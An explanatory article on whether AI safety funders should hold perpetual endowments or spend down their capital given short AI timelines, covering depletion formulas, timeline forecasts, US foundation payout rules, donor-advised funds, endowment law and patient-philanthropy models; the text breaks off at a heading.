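# Perpetual endowments and spend-down for AI safety organizations under short timelines

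## What the choice between endowment and spend-down involves

A perpetual endowment is capital that its holder keeps intact after inflation by spending each year only as much as the investments can replace. Many universities and old charitable foundations hold money this way. In a spend-down, the holder deliberately spends the capital along with the returns, so that the fund runs out by a chosen time. Both arrangements are common in philanthropy. The choice between them is unusually pressing for organizations that work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, because many of the people who give or receive the money think the event they are preparing for, transformative AI, may be close. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, and "short timelines" refers to the view that it is likely within a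 few years, up to about a decade.

A holder of money can go wrong in two ways here. Suppose that transformative AI arrives in 2030 and that a foundation has been paying out 5% of its assets a year. Most of its money is then still in the account, having paid for nothing during the years when it would have mattered. Or suppose that the foundation empties the account by 2030 and transformative AI arrives in 2045. Then it has nothing left for the fifteen years in which the important work and the important decisions take place. Spending faster lowers the first risk and raises the second, and no pace removes both. (Whether the leftover money in the first case is really wasted depends on what money can still buy after transformative AI arrives, which is a hard question in itself.)

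### Who holds the money

The payout rate is the share of a fund's assets that its holder spends or grants in a year. An operating reserve is unrestricted money (money that no donor has tied to a particular purpose) that a nonprofit holds to cover future running costs. Runway is how long an organization can operate at its planned spending without new income. A group that spends $4 million a year and has $3 million in reserve has a runway of nine months.

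A grantmaking funder, such as a foundation, has the most freedom to change how much it spends each year. Its staff costs are small compared with its grants, so it can double its giving one year and halve it the next, and the cut mostly hurts people outside the organization. US law sets a minimum yearly payout for private foundations, but above that minimum the choice is mostly about when to spend.

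A research nonprofit that lives on grants does not control how fast the money comes, but it does control the size of its reserve. Its version of the choice is therefore whether to hold six months of costs or two years. Most such groups cannot raise enough capital for an endowment. At a sustainable payout of 5%, a group with a $4 million budget needs $80 million, twenty times its yearly spending; at 3% it needs about $133 million. A donor who had $80 million for that group would also have to explain why, if the work is urgent, the group should receive only $4 million of it each year.

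A research institute with its own capital falls between these positions, because it owns its money, as a foundation does, but spends it on salaries. A foundation can go from a 5% payout to 25% by writing larger checks, provided it can find good recipients. An institute that did the same would have to grow to five times its size, find supervisors for all the new staff, and dismiss everyone when the money ran out. An institute that plans to spend down is therefore also planning to close, unless it expects other donors to take over.

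### How long capital lasts

The sustainable payout of an endowment is its real return after fees. If the investments earn 8% a year, inflation takes away 2.5 points and management fees another half a point, the holder can spend about 5% of the capital each year and the rest keeps its purchasing power. On $100 million that comes to $5 million a year, in constant dollars, forever. (The 5% is a round number for the sake of the sums. Nobody can promise it.)

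Above that level the capital shrinks, and a short calculation gives the date on which it runs out. Let K be the capital today, r the real return after fees, and S the amount that the holder spends each year in constant dollars. Returns add r times the current capital each year and spending takes away S. If S is larger than rK, the capital falls, a smaller capital earns less, and so it falls faster the next year. Solving for the moment when nothing remains gives

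T = −ln(1 − rK/S) / r

where T is the number of years and ln is the natural logarithm. The fraction rK/S is the part of the first year's spending that the returns cover. When S is no larger than rK, the formula has no finite answer, which is the perpetual case.

If an organization has $100 million earning 5% and spends $25 million a year, the returns cover a fifth of the first year's spending, so the money lasts T = −ln(0.8)/0.05, or about 4.5 years. With no return, it would last four years. The table gives the same calculation for other spending levels and returns.

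| Yearly spending from $100 million | Lasts at 3% real return | Lasts at 5% | Lasts at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 30.5 years | forever | forever |
| $7.5 million | 17.0 years | 22.0 years | 38.7 years |
| $10 million | 11.9 years | 13.9 years | 17.2 years |
| $25 million | 4.3 years | 4.5 years | 4.7 years |
| $50 million | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.2 years |

When spending is near the sustainable rate, how long the money lasts depends mostly on the return. Spending $5 million a year can continue indefinitely if the investments return 5%, but uses up the money in thirty years if they return 3%. At $25 million a year, the money lasts only about five months longer with a 7% return than with a 3% return. Someone who plans to spend everything within five years therefore gains little from a higher average return but could lose a lot in a crash. If the portfolio loses 30% at the outset,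 the money lasts three years instead of 4.5. The formula doesn't account for such swings because it assumes a constant return, and it also excludes new gifts.

A holder who starts from a closing date can solve the formula for yearly spending instead. To reach zero in T years, the holder must spend S = rK/(1 − e^(−rT)) a year. With the same $100 million at 5%, the holder can spend $12.7 million a year for ten years or $7.9 million a year for twenty.

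### How far the forecasts diverge

As of the end of 2026, informed forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century, and each is about a slightly different event. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this as mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid-2030. The group's latest update, from August, moved the forecasts slightly earlier, and a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in a July interview that his median for a further step, the full automation of AI research and development, was the end of 2028. The August forecasts assume that development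 goes as fast as is technically feasible. The dates would be later if governments or companies slowed it down, but the group doesn't say by how much.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May the institute asked its standing panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it happens, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median year for the panel's superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 2047. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting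 site, gave earlier dates than the panel. In late October 2026 their median was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first "general" AI, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036 for the latter. According to The Decoder, a weakly general AI is a single system that can, among other things, do the mathematics section of the SAT from a picture and explore all the rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A general AI must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, according to the criteria that the prediction market Manifold copied for its own *When will the first general AI system be devised*.

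Some of the gap clearly comes from the definitions. An AI that replaces programmers at one company could exist for years before any system beats nearly all accountants, editors and lawyers at an acceptable price. But people also disagree about the pace of progress, and the institute's panel may underestimate it. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was about 18 minutes short of the forecast, with more than seven months of the year left. The result hints that progress in one narrow area, software, may be faster than the panel expected, but it doesn't translate directly into a date for AGI as the panel defines it.

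The short forecasts also rest on fragile assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) pointed out that in the AI Futures Project's model, as it stood in February, changing a single parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The parameter governs whether the length of task that AI can handle grows faster than exponentially, and METR doubted that anyone could estimate it precisely. The AI Futures Project has since added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. All three gave similar dates, which somewhat encouraged the forecasters, but they remained very uncertain and acknowledged that their existing views might have unconsciously influenced their choice of inputs. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters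 and found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years, that AGI before 2030 was within the range of expert opinion, and that none of the forecasts looked especially reliable.

### Why the spread matters as well as the median

A fund that spends down to zero by the median date in a forecast of AI's arrival has an even chance of being empty when AI arrives, because half the probability lies after that date.

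The Metaculus forecast for general AI has a median of November 2030 and a wide spread. A funder who had $100 million in late October 2026, earned 5% a year and aimed to finish in November 2030 would spend about $27.6 million a year. Forecasters give a one-in-four chance that general AI arrives by March 2028, when about $67 million would remain unspent, and another one-in-four chance that it arrives after October 2036, six years or more after the last grant. If they all agreed on November 2030, give or take a few months, the same plan would be close to ideal. Two funders with the same median can therefore have good reason to spend at different rates if one is much less sure of it than the other.

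If the funder instead follows the institute's panel and spreads the $100 million over the 24 years to 2050, it can spend about $7.2 million a year. If general AI in the Metaculus sense then arrives in November 2030, about $90 million will remain unspent, compared with $100 million in a perpetual endowment. Over the next four years, a spend-down with a distant closing date is therefore nearly the same as an endowment, and it fails in nearly the same way if AI comes early.

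Funders also have to make grants well before the forecast dates, because grantees need time to hire people and produce something that AI developers or governments can use. If a new research group needs two years to do that, a grant to it in late 2026 comes too late for the earliest quarter of the Metaculus distribution, whatever the payout rate. Money for an established team can have an effect sooner. Work that takes a decade, such as training a generation of researchers, is useful mainly if AI comes late, and a fund that expects to close in four years has little reason to start it.

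Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on existential risk, makes the general case for planning around the whole distribution of possible timelines in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He argues that nobody can be sure when AI will have transformative effects, because the evidence isn't there, and that wise planning has to start from this uncertainty. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, he gave 2038 as his median for transformative AI and added that he couldn't rule it out within nine months. He thinks the uncertainty should affect what each person does, and should have a larger effect on how people working on the problem divide it among themselves. The same seems true of money. A single fund has to settle on one pace of spending, but several funders can cover both early and late arrival if some spend quickly, others hold back, and each knows roughly what the others are doing.

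A funder can revise its pace of spending as the forecasts change. In August 2025 the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, with an upper quartile of December 2041. By late October 2026 the median had moved twenty months earlier and the upper quartile about five years earlier. A funder who had held money back could have responded by spending faster. Had the forecasts moved later instead, a funder who had already spent everything could not have slowed down. Holding money back can't protect against general AI arriving before the forecasts have given any clear warning, or so soon after the warning that nobody can put the money to use.

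The forecasters may still disagree when the date is near. Lifland and Kokotajlo work in the same small group and use the same model. In the discussion under their August update with Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader observed that Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was by then less than two and a half years away, yet his forecast and Lifland's had come no closer together. Lifland replied that the gap in years had stayed about the same, and that he found this somewhat concerning.

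## What the law makes foundations, charities and donor-advised funds spend

US federal law requires private foundations to spend at least 5% of their investments each year. It sets no general minimum for public charities or donor-advised funds. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor gives money to it irrevocably and later recommends grants from it. Maximums on spending are rare, and most come from conditions that donors attached to their gifts.

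| Form in which the money is held | Minimum yearly spending | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private grantmaking foundation | About 5% of investment assets | None, unless its founding documents set one |
| Private operating foundation | Usually 3⅓% to 4¼%, on its own programs | None, unless its founding documents set one |
| Public charity, unrestricted money | None | None |
| Donor-advised fund | None for the single account | None |
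| Endowment that a donor restricted | No fixed figure | What is prudent; in some states, courts presume that more than 7% is not |
| Charitable limited liability company | None | None |

### The 5% minimum for private foundations

A private foundation is a charity that typically gets its money from one person, family or company. The U.S. Code sets the rule on its spending in *Internal Revenue Code § 4942* (2015). The main rates were the same in February 2026, according to a later copy, *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, all in investments, and no debt.

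The foundation first values its assets. For publicly traded securities, it uses the average of twelve monthly values. For most other holdings, such as shares in a private company, it uses one value a year. It leaves out assets it uses directly for charitable work, and the IRS's *Assets used for exempt purposes* lists research facilities and equipment among these. It counts stocks and bonds, even if all the income from them goes to charity. The foundation may then subtract 1.5% from the $1 billion as cash it needs for current expenses, which leaves $985 million. Five percent of that is $49.25 million.

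The foundation also subtracts the 1.39% tax on its investment income. If it took in $40 million in dividends, interest and realized gains, the tax is about $0.56 million and the final requirement is $48.7 million, or 4.87% of its assets. It would have to add back any grants that recipients returned. A smaller example in the Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* comes to 4.825%.

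The foundation can count grants to public charities, the reasonable administrative costs of charitable work, and equipment for that work toward the $48.7 million. It can also count program-related investments, which are loans or share purchases made mainly for a charitable purpose. It can't count the cost of managing its portfolio. A grant to another grantmaking foundation, or to a charity that the foundation or its insiders control, generally counts only if the recipient passes the money on by the end of the following year.

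The foundation has until the end of the next tax year to pay. The requirement for 2025, for example, is due by the end of 2026, according to the IRS instructions for the 2025 return. When asset prices rise fast, this delay makes the payment a smaller share of what the foundation owns. If its assets average $1 billion in one year and grow by 30% a year, they reach about $1.48 billion by the deadline, and the required $48.7 million is 3.3% of that.

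If the foundation has paid only $30 million by the deadline, it owes a 30% tax on the missing $18.7 million, or $5.6 million, and must still pay out the $18.7 million. The 30% tax can apply again a year later to whatever the foundation still hasn't paid out. Once the IRS has sent a notice of deficiency or assessed the 30% tax, a further 100% tax applies to the remainder, as an example in the Treasury Regulations shows. A foundation therefore gains nothing by paying the tax to hold on to the money.

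A foundation that pays more than the minimum can carry the excess forward for five years. Suppose the $1 billion foundation has met its earlier requirements and pays out $250 million in one year, about $201 million more than the minimum. If the remaining $750 million grows by 5% a year, the excess covers roughly the whole requirement for the next five years, and the foundation could legally make no grants in that time. The rule therefore suits a funder that wants to spend heavily now and keep something for later. It is less useful to a foundation that pays out 8% every year, because each year's payments count toward the requirement before any carried-over excess does, and excess that isn't needed within five years expires. The IRS says in its guidance that a foundation can't renew an old excess by relabeling this year's grants.

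A foundation can also set aside money for a specific project and count it toward the yearly minimum before paying it out. It must pay the money within five years and either persuade the IRS that a set-aside suits the project better than immediate payment or pass a test based on its cash payments. For a new foundation, the test requires cash payments over the first four years of only 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of each year's minimum. A foundation with $1 billion and a steady minimum of $48.7 million a year would have to pay out $97 million over those four years instead of $195 million. A new AI safety foundation of that size could therefore obey the law and spend less than a tenth of its money in four years, even if its founder expects transformative AI within that time.

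### Research institutes with their own capital

An institute that one donor endows, and that spends its money on its own researchers, can apply to be a private operating foundation, which is exempt from the tax on undistributed income. The IRS's *Request for private operating foundation classification under IRC 4942(j)(3)* sets out the two tests it must pass instead. The income test requires it to spend, directly on its own programs, at least 85% of either its net income, excluding long-term capital gains, or the 5% figure that grantmaking foundations use, whichever is less. The second test can be any one of three. An institute living on investments usually uses the endowment test, which requires it to spend two-thirds of the 5% figure, or 3⅓%, on those programs.

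With $1 billion in investments, the 5% figure is again $49.25 million. If the institute's net income is higher than that, it must spend 85% of the 5% figure, or $41.9 million. If its net income is only $25 million, because it holds shares that pay small dividends, the income test requires $21.3 million and the endowment test requires $32.8 million, so it must spend the larger amount. Grants to outside researchers generally don't count toward these requirements unless the institute is closely involved in the work.

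An institute could avoid the endowment test by putting at least 65% of its assets into buildings, equipment and other things it uses directly. A computing cluster for its own experiments would seem to qualify, and its cost would count as charitable spending in the year of purchase. The institute can meet the tests either in three years out of four or on the four years' combined totals, so it won't necessarily lose its status after one slow year. The law sets a lower spending minimum for it than for a grantmaking foundation, but in exchange requires it to do the charitable work itself.

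### Public charities and the gift that is too large

Most AI safety research nonprofits are public charities and have no minimum payout. A public charity with enough money to cover ten years of costs can legally spend it as slowly as its board chooses, subject to the board's usual duties of care and any conditions its donors set. Some organizations, such as universities and hospitals, qualify as public charities because of what they do, while others must show each year that enough of their money comes from the public.

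The ordinary public support test covers five years, the current one and the four before it. At least a third of the charity's total support in that time has to come from the public or from government. Gifts from any one donor count as public support only up to 2% of the total, though grants from government bodies and most other public charities count in full. A charity that falls below a third can still pass with 10% if other facts, such as a broad fundraising program and a representative board, show that it depends on the public. (A second version of the test, for charities that earn fees, also limits investment income to a third of support.)

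Suppose a group has received $1 million from each of twenty wealthy donors over five years, for a total of $20 million. Each donor counts for up to $400,000, so public support is $8 million, or 40%. If a new donor then gives $250 million, the total rises to $270 million and the limit for each donor rises to $5.4 million. The old gifts now count in full, but public support is only $25.4 million, or 9.4%, and the group fails both versions of the test. If the new gift were $80 million instead, public support would be 22%, and the group could still argue its case on the other facts. AI safety groups do receive gifts of this size, as the Future of Life Institute did in 2021.

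A charity that passes the support test in one year normally keeps its status through the next, and a new charity has five years before the test applies. A charity that keeps failing becomes a private foundation. In the IRS's *Determination Letter 201925019* (2019), an organization failed the test in several years and had too much investment income, so the IRS treated it as a grantmaking foundation. It owed two years of tax on its investment income, plus tax on money it should have paid out.

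The main protection is the exception for unusual grants. A charity may leave a gift out of the calculation if a disinterested donor gave it because of the charity's public character, the amount was unusual or unexpected, and including it would endanger the charity's status. A gift from an outsider qualifies more easily than one from a founder or board member, and the charity can ask the IRS to confirm the exception. But the exception covers only the gift. If the charity invests the money, the interest and dividends count each year as support that doesn't come from the public. A charity that keeps a very large gift as an endowment can therefore become a private foundation even though the gift itself qualified for the exception. Spending the gift within a few years mostly avoids this problem, so charities have a mild incentive to spend. A donor can also give through a donor-advised fund, because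 the sponsoring charity is then the legal giver and, under current rules, the whole amount counts as public support.

### Donor-advised funds

A donor to a donor-advised fund takes the tax deduction immediately. The sponsor then owns the money and can in principle refuse the donor's advice, though it rarely has reason to. Federal law doesn't require anyone to recommend a grant from a particular account by a particular date. Many sponsors have their own policies on inactive accounts, but these often require little.

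*The annual DAF report 2025* (Heist, Vance-McMullen and colleagues, 2025) provides the latest full count, for fiscal year 2024, compiled from sponsors' tax returns. TaxProf Blog reproduces the main figures. That year, 3.56 million donor-advised fund accounts held $326.45 billion in assets. Donors contributed $89.64 billion and sponsors granted $64.89 billion. The payout rate was 25.3%, about five times the foundation minimum.

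That rate depends on the denominator. Earlier editions of the report, from the National Philanthropic Trust, a large sponsor, divided the year's grants by assets at the end of the previous year, and the 2024 figures fit the same formula. Assets grew by 27.5% in 2024, which implies that they started at about $256 billion. The rate is 19.9% if grants are divided by assets at the end of 2024 instead. Using the previous year's assets raises the rate for a sponsor that is growing quickly, because new gifts count in the numerator as soon as donors grant them out but don't enter the denominator until the next year. Charityvest, a small sponsor, reported a payout rate of 118% for 2025, when it received $265 million, granted $119.2 million and saw its assets rise by 84%.

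The average payout rate is also a poor guide to what a typical account grants. The rate would be 25% if every account granted a quarter of its balance, or if a quarter of all the money passed through within a year and the rest never moved. Payouts also include billions of dollars a year that go to other providers of donor-advised funds rather than to working charities, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

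Critics want a mandatory minimum payout because the public gives up tax revenue when a donor contributes, but charities may not receive the money until years later. Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026), in *Gilded Giving 2026*, put the public subsidy at up to 73 cents for each dollar that an ultra-wealthy American donates, and object that the largest donors prefer intermediaries to direct support. A Senate bill that Congress didn't pass, the Accelerating Charitable Efforts Act of 2021, would have allowed the immediate income tax deduction for most accounts only with a promise to distribute the money within 15 years. Defenders of the present system point to the average payout of 25%, and some worry that a 5% minimum would lead donors to think 5% is enough. A minimum for each account would deal with idle accounts better than a minimum for each sponsor, since a sponsor could meet its minimum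 with grants from its most active accounts. But an account minimum would also burden people who are saving up for one large grant. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The Case for Ranking Donor-Advised Funds* instead proposes publicly ranking sponsors by the share of assets they deploy.

None of the proposals would do much for donors who expect short timelines. Fifteen years is longer than many AI safety donors are planning for, and a 5% minimum would leave most of the money in place. A donor-advised fund does let these donors give quickly, since they can take the deduction this year and recommend that the sponsor grant the entire balance next month.

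Private foundations can also count payments into a donor-advised fund toward their 5%. PKF O'Connor Davies' *Key Tax and Compliance Considerations for Private Foundation Year End Readiness* (2026), from an accounting firm, suggests this as a way to meet the minimum. This leaves a gap in the 5% rule, because the money can leave the foundation without reaching anyone who does the charitable work. If the foundation or its insiders advise the fund, the foundation has to explain on its return how the money will serve a charitable purpose. Few foundations seem to do this for now, as PKF O'Connor Davies (2026) reported in June that fewer than 2% used donor-advised funds.

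### Restricted endowments and board-designated funds

The real maximums on spending apply to money that a donor gave as an endowment. Every US state except Pennsylvania governs these funds under a version of the Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), which a national body of state law commissioners proposed in 2006. Under UPMIFA, a charity may spend as much of an endowment as it considers prudent, given the fund's purposes and intended duration. The board has to weigh factors including inflation, expected returns, the charity's other resources and the preservation of the fund.

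Under an optional clause in the model act, a board that spends more than 7% of a fund in a year is presumed to have acted imprudently. States including California and New York have adopted the clause. The charity calculates the 7% from the fund's average market value over at least three years. It can rebut the presumption with evidence, and spending less than 7% doesn't prove that the board was prudent. A belief that transformative AI is a few years away might support a higher rate for a fund whose purpose is AI safety, but that belief is hard to reconcile with a gift that the donor meant to last forever.

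If a donor's letter calls a gift an endowment, or tells the charity to use only the income, UPMIFA treats the gift as permanent unless other words limit its duration. A donor who writes "endowment" but only means a large gift for long-term use therefore limits what the charity can spend. While the donor is alive, the charity can lift the restriction with the donor's written consent, as long as the money stays in charitable use. After the donor's death, the charity will usually need a court, which can change a restriction that has become impracticable or wasteful, or adapt it to circumstances the donor didn't foresee.

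A board can also set aside unrestricted money and call it an endowment. UPMIFA's definition of an endowment fund excludes such board-designated funds, and the board can reverse the designation by a vote. The two kinds of fund may look alike on a website and hold the same investments. Whether a nonprofit can spend half of a $20 million "endowment" next year depends on who restricted the money.

The law of England and Wales makes a similar distinction in different terms. Trustees ordinarily can't spend the capital of a permanent endowment, but they can choose to spend the capital of an expendable one. They can also lift the restriction on a permanent endowment if they are satisfied that this would serve the charity's purposes more effectively, though for larger funds they have to involve the regulator, the Charity Commission. Trustees have a general duty to spend income within a reasonable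 time, but there is no equivalent of the American 5% requirement.

### Shares in a business, and companies in place of foundations

A separate rule limits how much of a company a private foundation may own. The foundation and its "disqualified persons" (mainly its large donors, its managers and their families) generally can't together hold more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The limit is 35% if outsiders control the company, and the foundation may always hold up to 2%. If a founder keeps 15% of an AI company and gives a foundation 10%, the foundation can keep 5% and must dispose of the rest, normally within five years of the gift. After that, it faces a tax of 10% of the value of the excess and eventually one of 200%.

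The rule forces a foundation to sell shares or give them away, but doesn't make it spend the proceeds of a sale. For an endowment of AI company shares, such as the OpenAI Foundation's, the first question is whether the holder is a private foundation. If it is, it must also meet the 5% minimum on shares that may pay no dividend and have no public market, so it needs cash from elsewhere or has to give away some of the shares.

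Some donors avoid both rules by using a limited liability company, as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan did for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative in 2015. Because such a company isn't legally a charity, it can hold any amount of stock, invest for profit, lobby, and spend at any pace. The owners get a tax deduction only when the company's money goes to a charity, and charity law doesn't stop them from taking back money still in the company for themselves.

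### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The July 2025 tax law, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, did not change the 5% minimum. The version the House of Representatives passed in May would have raised the tax on foundations' investment income in tiers, up to 10% for those with assets of at least $5 billion. The final law left out the increase, so the rate is still 1.39%.

The law did change donors' incentives. From 2026, people who itemize can deduct only the part of their gifts that exceeds 0.5% of their income, and those in the top bracket save at most 35 cents in tax per dollar. Many gave before these limits took effect. In an interview with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the head of the National Philanthropic Trust credited both the tax changes and the stock market for a surge in giving. Jon Bergdoll, a researcher at Indiana University, expected most gifts rushed for tax reasons to sit in foundations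 and donor-advised funds until the donors had originally planned to give, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *Giving USA report shows donors gave U.S. charities $617 billion in 2025* (2026). A rise in charitable assets at the end of 2025 therefore did not show that working charities would get money sooner.

The IRS also ruled in 2026 that a foundation may recalculate past years, including years closed to audit, to find its correct carryover. EY (2026) noted that the same ruling forbids using an excess payment more than once. A private ruling binds the IRS only for the taxpayer who requested it, but this one may help a foundation that has undercounted its earlier giving.

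### How a minimum becomes a habit

The law does not force foundations to spend slowly, since the largest ones spend just above a legal minimum rather than at a maximum. *Biggest foundations barely donate enough to charity* (Cohn, 2026) reported in September that they were barely exceeding 5%. Foundations as a whole give somewhat more. According to PKF O'Connor Davies, they held nearly $1.8 trillion in 2025 and gave $118 billion, or about 6.6%. That share had hardly changed since 2010, when they held $653 billion and gave $42 billion, or 6.4%.

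A 5% payout rate appeals to boards because it is also roughly what an endowment can sustain. The investment committee then aims for a return of 5% plus inflation and costs, and the managers hire enough staff to give away 5%. After some years, a proposal to spend 15% looks like a threat to the institution, even though no statute prohibits it.

Congress made this easier in 1981. Until then a foundation had to pay out 5% or its net income, whichever was higher. Interest rates were well above 10%, so a foundation with many bonds had to give away interest it needed to keep up with inflation. Congress removed the income requirement, and from 1982 a foundation could reinvest everything above 5%. A later tax rule discouraged bursts of giving. Before 2020 a foundation could cut its investment tax from 2% to 1% by giving more than its recent average, but one unusually generous year raised the average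 it had to beat for the next five. A flat rate of 1.39% removed this disincentive in 2020.

It is harder to tell how much of the clustering the legal minimum causes. Founders who want their foundations to be permanent would probably choose a rate near 5% without any law, and some might choose a lower one, in which case the rule makes their foundations spend slightly faster. The habit explanation fits better where a board has never decided that the foundation should be permanent and has budgeted for the minimum each year. Those boards could vote to change their spending rate, after checking that neither the founding documents nor the terms of particular gifts require them to preserve the capital.

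## The case for giving later

Some donors think that even giving away 5% a year is too fast. Patient philanthropy means investing charitable money now in order to give more, or give more effectively, much later, possibly centuries after the donor's death. The economist Philip Trammell concluded in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020) that patient philanthropists should in most circumstances invest most of their resources. The idea appeals to longtermists, who think our actions matter mostly for their effects on the very long-run future. But many longtermists also think that the next few decades could decide humanity's fate, which is somewhat at odds with waiting to give.

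The argument for giving later assumes that investments grow, that the donor cares as much about people in the future as about people alive today, that later opportunities to do good are not much worse than present ones, and that the fund survives and is run by people who still want what the donor wanted.

### Why money might outgrow the cost of doing good

Trammell explained the financial case to Wiblin, Lempel and Harris in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (2020). US shares had returned over 7% a year after inflation for a century, enough to multiply money roughly a thousandfold. He didn't promise that this would continue. The case depends on whether investments grow faster than the cost of helping people, and he thinks they usually do, because most investors are impatient.

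Suppose a safe investment pays 6% a year and the cost of making someone better off by a given amount rises by 4% a year. Investors who accept 6% are then treating wellbeing next year as worth about 2% less than wellbeing now. A donor who doesn't share that preference gains about 2% a year by waiting, and the gain compounds. Land prices reflect the same impatience. According to Trammell, a hundred-year lease costs about 90% as much as buying the land outright, so someone who buys the land and sells the lease pays about 10% of the price for ownership of the land after the first century.

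Bouchard, in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy* (2025), objects that the recipients could invest the money themselves. If poor people received $10 billion today and invested it at 7%, they would have $8.68 trillion in 2126. If they would rather spend it, a donor who waits seems to be overruling them. The patient donor can answer that people discount what happens to their descendants, who have no say in the decision. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on whether the donor is serving the people alive now or everyone who will ever live. The objection matters less for a funder trying to prevent a catastrophe, because that funder isn't giving money to people who could invest it instead.

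### How much a patient funder spends

Economists have a standard formula for the best pace of spending. As before, K is the fund's capital and r is its real return, while x is the amount it spends in a year. The discount rate ρ (rho) is the rate at which the funder values a benefit less for each year it is delayed. η (eta) measures how quickly extra spending loses value. The last dollar spent in a year does good in proportion to x^(−η), so doubling the year's spending cuts what that dollar achieves to a half when η = 1 and to a quarter when η = 2.

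A funder can spend a dollar now or invest it for t years, by which time it has become e^(rt) dollars. Discounting multiplies the value of what those dollars do by e^(−ρt). In the best plan the funder can't gain by moving a dollar in either direction, so

x₀^(−η) = e^((r − ρ)t) · x_t^(−η)

Solving this for x_t shows that spending should grow at the rate g = (r − ρ)/η. The funder also has to be able to afford the plan. A stream of spending that starts at x₀ and grows at g costs x₀/(r − g) in today's money, and this has to equal K. The share of capital to spend each year is therefore r − g, or

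x₀/K = (ρ + (η − 1)r)/η

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2024) starts from the same result in different notation. The funder spends the same fraction of its capital each year.

When η = 1, the share equals ρ, whatever the return. A higher return makes waiting more productive, but it also makes the funder richer, so it can spend more now, and the two effects cancel. With $100 million, a discount rate of 1% and a return of 5%, the funder spends $1 million in the first year. The capital grows by 4% a year, and after fifty years the funder has about $740 million and spends $7.4 million. The table gives the share for other values, all with a 5% return.

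| How fast extra spending loses value | ρ = 1% | ρ = 5% | ρ = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | no best plan | 5% | 15% |
| η = 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| η = 2 | 3% | 5% | 7.5% |
| η = 4 | 4% | 5% | 6.25% |

The formula gives a negative number in the top left cell, where returns to extra spending diminish so slowly that the funder would always do better to wait longer. As η rises, a patient funder spends more now, because extra dollars would achieve little later, when the fund is much richer. When ρ equals r, the best plan is a perpetual endowment, whatever the value of η. When ρ is higher than r, the capital shrinks, though in this formula it never quite reaches zero. A foundation that earns 5% and pays out 5% is therefore acting as if it discounted the future at 5% a year, unless returns to its spending diminish very fast.

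A funder who counts future people equally still needs a discount rate above zero. Michael Dickens's *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* argues that we probably shouldn't give future beings less moral weight, but should discount for the chance of extinction, expropriation (someone seizing the money), value drift (the fund's managers changing their goals) and changes in the opportunities to give. The 1% above therefore depends on several guesses about these factors. If good opportunities lost 4% of their value every year, ρ would be 5% and the patient funder would behave like an ordinary foundation.

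### When other donors are in a hurry

The formula describes a funder acting alone. Trammell's 2024 model instead has two funders who pay for the same public good and differ only in their capital and patience. The impatient funder spends everything first. The patient funder waits because the early years are already well funded, so an extra dollar does little then, while nobody else will fund the later years.

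Let B be the starting capital, with the subscripts I and P for the impatient and the patient funder. When η = 1, the patient funder starts spending after

t* = ln(1 + (B_I ρ_I / B_P ρ_P) · e^(ρ_P/ρ_I − 1)) / ρ_I

years. Suppose the impatient funder has $900 million and discounts at 5%, and the patient funder has $100 million and discounts at 1%. With a 5% return, the patient funder spends nothing for 61 years. By then its $100 million has grown to about $2.1 billion, and it begins to spend 1% of that a year. Acting alone, it would have started with $1 million in the first year. The impatient funder also gains from the arrangement. It knows that someone else will look after the later years, so it empties its account in 61 years, whereas it would take 77 if both funders had to commit to their plans at the same time.

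Other outcomes are possible in the model, including cooperative ones that both funders prefer. But if the funders behave this way, a legal minimum payout badly hurts small patient funders. As such a funder's share of the money in its field approaches zero, even a modest minimum becomes almost as harmful as losing its entire budget. Trammell applies this to the American debate on donor-advised funds, where critics take slow payouts as a sign of tax avoidance. He thinks slow payouts may also be sensible planning by donors who see everyone else spending too fast.

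Owen Cotton-Barratt reached nearly the opposite conclusion about existential risk in *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* (2015). Other things being equal, he favored doing the work earlier, and working on risks that might come early, because nobody knows when the risks will arrive, extra work has diminishing returns, and he expected more people to work on them in the future. Both arguments favor funding the years that other donors neglect, but they differ on which years those are. In Trammell's model, today's funders run out of money and nobody replaces them, so the later years are neglected. When a field is young and attracts new money every year, the present is neglected instead, and that seems the better description of AI safety so far.

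### Whether later opportunities are as good

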